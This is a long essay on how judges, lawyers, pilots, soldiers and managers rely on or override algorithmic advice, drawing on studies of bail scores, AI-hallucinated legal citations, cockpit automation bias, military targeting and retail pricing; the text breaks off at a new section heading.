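*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a system that a large mid-Atlantic city used from 2016 to 2020 to recommend whether to detain or release defendants. It added up points for facts such as the defendant's age, age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. Each defendant received one total for the risk of missing court, up to 73, and another for the risk of a new arrest, up to 30. The system converted each total to a score from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone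 else, with or without regular check-ins.

The judge receives a report with the recommendation, both scores and the facts behind them. It also includes information that the algorithm ignores, such as a description of the charges and an officer's notes about signs of mental illness. The judge can release the defendant, attach conditions, set bail or order detention, and can override the recommendation for any reason. European law also calls for the power to override high-risk AI systems. Judges in this city generally decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything during it, so most of what they knew beyond the score came from the report.

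They used their freedom unevenly. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

It is hard to tell whether those overrides were mistakes, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. Strict judges also see less misconduct than lenient ones, simply because they release fewer people.

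Angelova and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 14 of those would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge made worse choices than the algorithm, however strict or lenient one thinks judges should be.

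The figure of 14 is an estimate, because the judge detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could look at judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores and infer from their cases what the detained defendants would have done if released.

An analysis using this method covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

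The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They probably differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the worse judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address.

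The worse judges also reacted to other defendants' cases. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that their release rate for other defendants was about 12 percentage points lower two work periods after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The better judges did not react this way. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but had similar politics and years of experience.

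A court could not reliably restrict overrides of the algorithm to the best tenth of its judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who those judges are.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results whether they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes. They ran these checks because the judges might have been pursuing another goal, such as preventing violence even if it meant more missed court dates.

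### A trial in which the judge did better

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of human judgment in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly selected the cases in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which requires no deposit. The published analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and they present it as an illustration of their method rather than their final results.

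The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when able to see it, but the judge's decisions did not measurably improve. The main analysis counted a decision as an error if the judge released someone on a signature who then committed a new crime, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have committed one.

Nobody can observe unnecessary bail directly, but randomisation makes it possible to measure how the PSA changes it. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Without the PSA, the judge releases 57 of those 75 on a signature and imposes unnecessary bail on the other 18. With the PSA, the judge releases 55 and imposes unnecessary bail on 20. The researchers can observe the 57 and the 55 without knowing the 75. They can still measure the change because the groups with and without the PSA contain,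 on average, the same share of defendants who would stay out of trouble, so two fewer correct releases mean two more cases of unnecessary bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every decision had followed the PSA's recommendation. No group in the trial was handled this way, so they could calculate only upper and lower limits. Even so, following the PSA alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, with no clear difference in releases that led to new crimes. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

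Whether this makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad each type of error is. The results clearly favour the judge if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. If the two are equally bad, the results don't clearly favour either across all defendants, though the PSA clearly made more errors than the judge with non-white defendants.

### How both results can be true

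| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Place** | Large mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, Wisconsin |
| **Judges** | 62 | "The same human judge" with and without the score |
| **Cases** | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| **Decision** | Release or detain | Signature release or cash bail |
| **Bad outcome** | Missed court date or new arrest | New crime, in the main analysis |
| **Comparison** | Judges who saw the score, against the algorithm at the same release rate | A judge with the score, the judge without it, and the recommendation alone |

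The last row matters most. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and tested only whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which also depend on its threshold for recommending cash bail. A system with a harsh threshold will recommend more unnecessary bail than a lenient judge would impose, even if it ranks defendants better. The two methods could lead to these opposite conclusions about the same judge and algorithm.

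The Wisconsin trial covered only one judge, so it can't show how a typical judge would compare with an algorithm. If about one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, as in the mid-Atlantic city, Dane County's judge may be one of them. All the judges in Angelova's study saw the score, so the study can't show whether they would have decided better or worse without it.

The studies give courts little reason to assume that judges will decide better after seeing a score, or that judges will correct its errors by overriding it. They also give courts considering automated bail a reason to examine the threshold for recommending cash bail before they examine the algorithm. A county could keep the PSA's ranking of defendants and change the threshold to recommend cash bail for fewer of them.

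Recommendations can influence even judges who often override them. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

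Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. A judge who releases a defendant against a "detain" recommendation may have to answer for it if the defendant commits a crime, whereas a judge who follows a "release" recommendation can point to that advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) develop the same idea in a mathematical model, in which a recommendation acts as a default and people see a downside to departing from it.

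### Lawyers who file invented cases

The best-known example of over-reliance in law is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

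In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had not corrected the record promptly. The judge also made them write to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By late November 2026 it contained 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

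Fewer than half of these cases involve a lawyer's mistake. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 cases worldwide involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

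The database counts decisions, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. We would also need to know how many filings relied on AI, including those whose authors found and removed the fake cases, and how many fake cases nobody noticed. The count also rises when judges and opponents look harder for fake cases. Some entries record only a warning, and a few involve AI use that the court never confirmed.

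This is why people can draw opposite conclusions from the same database. In February 2026, the federal appeals judge Elrod (2026) cited it in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* as evidence of a worsening problem. But Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models. The fall may turn out to be smaller, because Charlotin adds decisions as they come to light and the latest quarters are probably the least complete.

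Mistakes may also be getting harder to see. Elrod observes that fake quotations from real cases now often replace fake cases. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to concede. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to check whether it supports the argument.

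Even answers from specialist products need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### What the courts have done about it

American appeals courts imposed several penalties in the first half of 2026. In *Fletcher*, a lawyer's brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer first blamed publicly available versions of the cases, then admitted using AI but said it was only to organise and tidy the text. The court did not believe this, concluded that the lawyer had taken no steps to verify the brief's factual claims, and imposed a $2,500 sanction.

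In March, another appeals court ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, along with their opponents' legal fees and double costs. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces parts of the opinion, which lists more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. The case is only tentative evidence of over-trust in AI, because the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations (LawNext, *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*, 2026).

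In June, a third court fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that they repeatedly denied that AI was responsible and blamed typing errors. They eventually accepted that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission, and that they themselves had not checked the citations before filing. The lawyers had therefore unknowingly relied on AI through their brief writers, which a firm would miss if it only asked its lawyers whether they use chatbots.

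Fines alone may not persuade lawyers to check citations. Checking a brief with 20 citations would cost $300 if each took three minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among the American lawyers' entries that recorded one, so avoiding the payment justifies the check only if the lawyer has at least a 10% chance of having to pay for a fake case in the brief. Only 158 of the 587 entries recorded any payment.

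That sum excludes the harm to the client, the risk of suspension and the embarrassment, any of which should justify an hour's work. Opponents now also have a financial reason to look for fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered them.

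### Officials who noticed a faulty score

Public officials have sometimes caught a system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect with the help of a program that uses public records to score the family's risk from 1 to 20.

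For a time, a technical fault caused the program to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is what appropriate reliance should look like. The staff had an advantage over the bail judges because they had heard the caller's allegations, which the program did not use, and could look at the family's records themselves. They had grounds to doubt a score that seemed too low for a family with a long history of serious reports.

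However, the researchers compared each score with the one the program should have shown. The results suggest that staff could detect a malfunction, but don't show that they could improve on the program when it was working properly, which most of Angelova's judges failed to do.

### Do officials follow advice that fits a stereotype?

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. For example, an official might accept a high fraud score for an immigrant but question the same score for someone else.

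In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made a decision about schoolteachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second, with 904, found the same, and also that people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

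The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence, which is the tendency to follow advice that fits one's stereotypes. The evidence for this tendency therefore comes from the general public, and the study does not prove that officials share it.

The third result is hard to interpret because the experiment took place shortly after a scandal in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination at the time, or they may always be less prone to selective adherence than the public. Repeating the experiment now, or in a country without such a scandal, would help show which explanation is right.

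If officials behave this way, an overall acceptance rate could hide it. Suppose a fraud program wrongly flags ten immigrants and correctly flags ten other people, and an official accepts every flag on the immigrants and rejects the rest. The official has got every case wrong, but the 50% acceptance rate looks like healthy scepticism.

### Why one profession errs in both directions

Many judges reject good scores while some lawyers accept invented cases, perhaps because rejecting advice takes less work for a judge than for a lawyer. A judge has to make a decision about the defendant anyway, with the report already open, and can override a score in a moment. A lawyer who doubts a chatbot's research has to redo some of it. A general attitude to machines is unlikely to explain the difference, because judges and lawyers have similar training.

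The two kinds of advice also look different. A risk score of 5 out of 6 leaves room for exceptions, and a judge who knows something about the defendant can easily believe that this is one. A case invented by an AI tool has a plausible name, court and page number, just like a real one, so the reader sees no reason to doubt it.

Neither judges nor lawyers reliably learn from their mistakes. A judge who detains a harmless defendant never finds out that the detention was unnecessary. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief usually hears nothing if the citations happen to be real, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time.

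If this account is right, we would expect judges to make the same mistake as lawyers when they do the same kind of work, and some have. Elrod's count of American cases leaves out fabricated material that judges introduced.

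## How do pilots, air traffic controllers and soldiers use automated systems?

In flight simulators, professional pilots have shut down healthy engines because a computer falsely reported a fire. Under international rules, crews facing a threatened collision must now obey an automatic system even when a human controller disagrees. Much less is known about soldiers, because most experiments on military AI have tested civilians or cadets.

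### The false engine-fire warning

Professional pilots, like the students in Skitka's experiment, can trust automation too much. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment in which airline pilots flew simulated routes with automation that sometimes failed. The best-known event, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), was a false fire warning from the engine-monitoring system on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire.

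In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but didn't apply it in the cockpit. Shutting down the engine could be defended as caution, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire could destroy it, but the pilots themselves did not consider it the safer choice.

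Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that some of the pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several other fire indications that had not been present. A pilot who sincerely remembers checking may not have checked, so investigators who interview pilots about such errors also need a recording of what the instruments showed.

Making pilots accountable for their decisions had no significant effect on their performance. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

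To test whether a second pilot is a safeguard, Skitka had 144 students do the joystick task described earlier, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid gave six wrong directives, and participants followed 3.25 of them on average. Working in pairs made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every directive. Participants who were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed fewer wrong directives, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still followed more than four in ten, and the training did not reduce omission errors.

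Unlike real crews, the student pairs had not trained together, and the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. A parallel study at NASA found that professional two-person crews made the same kinds of error, but it included no pilots flying alone, so it can't show how much a second pilot helps.

Even a pilot who wants to check an automated system may find it hard. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, apparently because the crew had selected the wrong descent mode. They probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute. Mosier says the two set-ups look very similar. In a later study by Mosier's group, pilots who saw conflicting information generally took longer and checked more, but those under time pressure searched less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses.

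### When a controller and a machine disagree

Most airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger less than a minute before the aircraft would meet and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the DHL plane to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions and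 repeated the order to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or if both had followed TCAS. The controller expected the DHL plane to stay level while the Tupolev passed beneath it. Under the TCAS instructions, the Tupolev would have passed above. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the DHL crew followed TCAS.

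A pilot can check an engine fire warning against other instruments, but no instrument shows what another crew is about to do. Even if the Tupolev's crew had trusted TCAS exactly as much as it deserved, they could not have known whether the DHL crew would obey it. Germany's accident investigators also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the two crews could not count on each other to respond in the same way.

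In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that crews must follow an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This duty applies regardless of how much a pilot trusts TCAS. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

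Under this rule, a crew may sometimes obey a bad instruction. The rule is still justified because TCAS has fresh information about both aircraft, there is no time for discussion, and each crew's safety depends on what the other does. Few other automated decisions meet all those conditions. The sepsis protocol that Adam Hart refused to follow took a similar decision away from nurses, but Hart could examine the patient, and nobody else's safety depended on Hart giving the fluid.

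### What aviation professionals would accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed 231 aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. The respondents answered by January 2024, and the agency published the results in September 2025. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an average rating of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance combined, and 4.34 for acceptance alone. The report treats 3.5 as the midpoint, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so the average response was only slightly positive.

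The report's summary states that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but the actual count was 171 of 231, or 74%. This figure makes respondents seem more hostile than they were, because they had eight chances to object. In each of the first three scenarios, about 35% of those who answered were against and about half were in favour. If every respondent had an independent 35% chance of rejecting each of the eight scenarios, 97% would have rejected at least one. The actual share was lower, so a sizeable minority evidently had no strong objection to any of them.

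The scenarios drew different objections:

- **Replacing air traffic controllers** got the lowest rating overall. Respondents were sure that controllers would lose skills they did not practise, and so would be unable to take over if the system failed.
- **Monitoring a lone pilot's body**, including brain activity and eye movements, came second from bottom. Here people worried about privacy and about what employers would do with the data. Asked what would make it acceptable, one replied, "Nothing. Would quit job."
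- **Starting a go-around**, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away, raised the question of blame. The pilot could override the system, but respondents wanted to know who would answer for a go-around that went wrong.
- **Inspecting an aircraft's structure** with a drone and an AI system troubled people because a human engineer would still have to sign the aircraft off. In this scenario the older methods of inspection no longer worked, so the engineer would be vouching for a check that they could not repeat.

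Respondents were most positive about AI that assigns airlines to airport terminals, which has little to do with safety.

These are opinions about hypothetical systems, from volunteers who mostly worked directly with AI, so they can't show how a pilot would respond to a real go-around system. They do show that better accuracy alone would not persuade everyone to accept these systems, because some people would object to a brain monitor even if it were perfectly accurate.

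*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), calls for calibrated trust based on evidence about each system. The associations object to regulators promoting trust in AI as a "branding exercise". They want pilots to understand how a system works, know the confidence level of its output and challenge that output when necessary.

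The associations also want AI to offer pilots options, "never a fixed outcome", and to leave the choice and the action to the pilot. That seems sensible for choosing an airport to divert to, but it would not work for collision avoidance, where two crews choosing freely might both descend. Part of the associations' argument is that pilots should control the decision as long as they answer for the result. But only 6% of EASA's respondents thought that the person using an AI system should be the one held accountable, while 39% named the organisation that deploys it.

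### Experiments on military decisions

Armed forces have both over-trusted and under-trusted automated systems. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

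Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20% of AI recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. On this view, beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but don't yet recognise its limits.

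The curve shows who followed the advice, but it is weaker evidence of who was wrong to do so. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so about half were right. Participants did little better, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds with no time limit, so switching did little to lower their accuracy. It may also have been reasonable, especially for those who read that the algorithm had "undergone extensive testing". The low figure for experts could reflect good judgment or a general reluctance to take advice.

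Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching 8.5% of the time when it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians switched almost equally often in the two cases, 11.7% and 11.4% of the time.

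Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have made the cadets better calibrated. A simpler explanation for much of the difference in switching is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to keep their own answers. Their response to the information about testing is better evidence of calibration, because skill at the task doesn't explain it as easily. Even so, cadets in a classroom are a poor guide to how officers would behave at war. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

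### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States has used AI in targeting on a large scale. Its Maven system, supplied by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources to help staff identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook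 India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software can work as designed and still pass on an old record that lists a school as a military building. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, whoever approved the strike showed automation bias only if they could have found evidence against the record in the time they had, such as one of the ignored warnings.

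A smaller staff has less time for each target. Twenty people each working one 12-hour shift could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes of one person's time, while 2,000 people could give each target 24 hours. The staff in the Iran war may have been much larger than 20, and planners may have checked many targets before the war began. An official account would need to establish how long anyone spent on the school and when they last looked at a recent image of it.

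## When do managers, loan officers and recruiters overrule algorithms?

Managers tend to overrule an algorithm when its recommendation conflicts with a rule of thumb they already use, and these overrides often cost their company money. Overrides are more likely to help when the person has specific information that the system lacks, or when the system has little data to work from.

How often people overrule algorithms varies widely between workplaces. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021) that packers at the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, departed from an algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding an inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year. Neither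 figure shows whether the people or the algorithm made better decisions.

### Informed and habitual overrides

Alibaba's algorithm assigned items to boxes and set the order in which workers should pack them, to waste as little space as possible. Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for departing from its instructions. In an information deviation, the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a jumper squashes flat and choose a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly, and might choose a larger box because packing tightly is fiddly.

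Overall, the departures slowed packing. Sun and colleagues tested a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and adjusted its instructions for those packages. In a trial that randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, workers moved 23.8% of these packages to a larger box, down from 29.5%, and packed them 4.5% faster on average.

In shops and offices, people who override an algorithm without being well informed are usually acting out of habit, applying the same rule or preference to case after case. These overrides can look identical to informed ones in a company's records.

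### Old habits at Zara

In 2008 the Spanish fashion chain Zara tested a system that recommends prices for clearance sales, and the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it gradually around the world, but let the manager for each country set the final prices. In the winter sale of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in countries where the shops were franchises.

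When managers departed from a recommended price, they more often set a lower price than a higher one. Frequently, the system recommended no change and the manager cut the price. The median recommended cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

Before Zara introduced the system, managers had marked goods down when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that this habit persisted, with managers about one percentage point more likely to override the system for each extra week that the stock would take to sell out. But selling everything may not bring in the most money. A shop with 100 coats might sell 80 at €50 and take €4,000, or sell all 100 at €35 and take €3,500. Zara's bonuses rewarded revenue, so managers had no financial reason to put clearing stock ahead of revenue.

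With each extra price to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the system, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to. Apparently, when they were busy, managers of Zara's own shops fell back on their old rule and franchise managers let the system decide.

Zara tried to get managers to accept more recommendations by changing what they saw on the screen. In 2011 it added a measure of the revenue they were earning, which made no clear difference. In 2012 it added the previous year's figure for comparison, and franchise managers' acceptance rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops. The second change probably helped, but Zara introduced it everywhere at once, so franchise managers may just have been catching up. Acceptance rose most among those who had accepted the fewest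 recommendations and fell among those who had accepted the most, as we would also expect if some of the earlier differences were due to chance.

### What store staff know and what they misread

Store managers sometimes improve on an automated system. In *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007) studied five supermarkets where managers could change automatic orders. The managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The system did not account for in-store handling costs or the extra sales that better-stocked shelves could bring, and the researchers concluded that the managers' changes added value.

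The researchers then built a method that imitated these changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar levels of stock. The managers' knowledge was valuable, but it concerned a regular feature of the job, so a better system could make most of these overrides unnecessary. Overrides based on knowledge of a single event, such as a street closing on Thursday, would be harder to eliminate.

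Staff at another chain seem to have overruled their system because they misread the sales figures. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines orders for packaged meat and ready meals at three upmarket European supermarkets. Staff changed about 21% of the system's proposed orders, usually downwards. They reduced 21% of orders for products that had run out in the previous week, compared with 15% for products that had not.

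The study attributes smaller orders for products that have just sold out to **censorship bias**, which means treating sales as if they were demand. Suppose a store sells 30 lasagnes by two o'clock and runs out, although customers would have bought 50 by closing time. The system allows for the lost sales and proposes a large order. An employee who sees only that the store sold 30 thinks the proposal is excessive and reduces it.

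After adjustment for other differences, such as the size of the proposed order, staff were only 1.9 percentage points more likely to reduce an order if the product had recently run out. When they did reduce an order, the estimated chance of running out was 37% if the product had recently run out and 15% if it had not. Much of this gap is not due to the override, because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again anyway.

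The researchers used records from two more stores to simulate three rules for blocking reductions. Staff in these stores had made 842 reductions, and a stockout had followed 154 of them.

| Reductions blocked | Number blocked | Number that had led to stockouts | Change in profit | Change in cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
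| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |

The profit on a product was about four times its holding cost, so a 1% rise in profit was worth about four times as much as a 1% rise in holding costs. Blocking reductions after a recent stockout would therefore have brought in about four times what it cost. Blocking small reductions would have prevented the most stockouts but lost money, because most of those reductions had saved stock without causing a shortage.

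The trigger for an override indicated its quality better than the size of the override did. However, 77 of the 128 reductions that the best rule would have blocked had not led to a stockout, so many of the blocked decisions were harmless or useful. The simulation also ignores customers who would have bought something similar instead.

### Where the system has little data

People may do better than a system when it has little past data to learn from. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested this at a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overall, the merchants' overrides significantly reduced profitability. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

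A plausible reason is that a growing product has a short sales history, and its past sales understate future demand. An older product has a longer record, so the merchant has less to add.

*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found that a model of a salesperson's pricing usually earned higher profits than the salesperson, but that human judgment was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. Inside knowledge probably doesn't explain the advantage with unfamiliar clients, since the salesperson presumably knows little about them either. People may simply be better than a model at handling cases unlike those it has learned from.

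But unusual conditions also give people an excuse to override algorithms for bad reasons. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes managers at a large retailer whose overrides improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when others in the business pressured them or their incentives conflicted with accurate forecasting.

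### Can an algorithm pick out the good overrides?

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, ran two experiments that show how much the quality of overrides varies. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in one kind of clothing can increase the discount, but must choose the same discount for every country. They know about new fashions that the algorithm may miss, but cannot adjust for differences between countries, such as those between Italian and Swedish customers.

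In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) took the half of the managers' overrides that looked worst judged by predicted profit margins, and secretly blocked a random selection of them for 15 days. Prices rose by 30% and sales fell by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit increase was so large partly because some of these products were losing money at the managers' prices.

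The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides whether they looked good or bad. Among products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not reliably change. Blocking overrides predicted to be better than average reduced profit, while blocking the others appeared to raise it, though this increase could have been due to chance.

These results support keeping some overrides, though the good ones didn't necessarily depend on information that only managers had. The company's own software predicted which overrides would be profitable, so it must already have had some of the relevant information. Huelden and colleagues think the good overrides helped partly because safety limits prevented the algorithm from changing prices too sharply. Managers could exceed those limits when a large discount made sense, so they contributed the authority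 to make the change as well as their knowledge.

The experiments may also make the algorithm look better than it is because each lasted only about two weeks. Clothes that don't sell at a higher price take up space and may need a deeper discount later in the season.

### Recruiters who hired against a test

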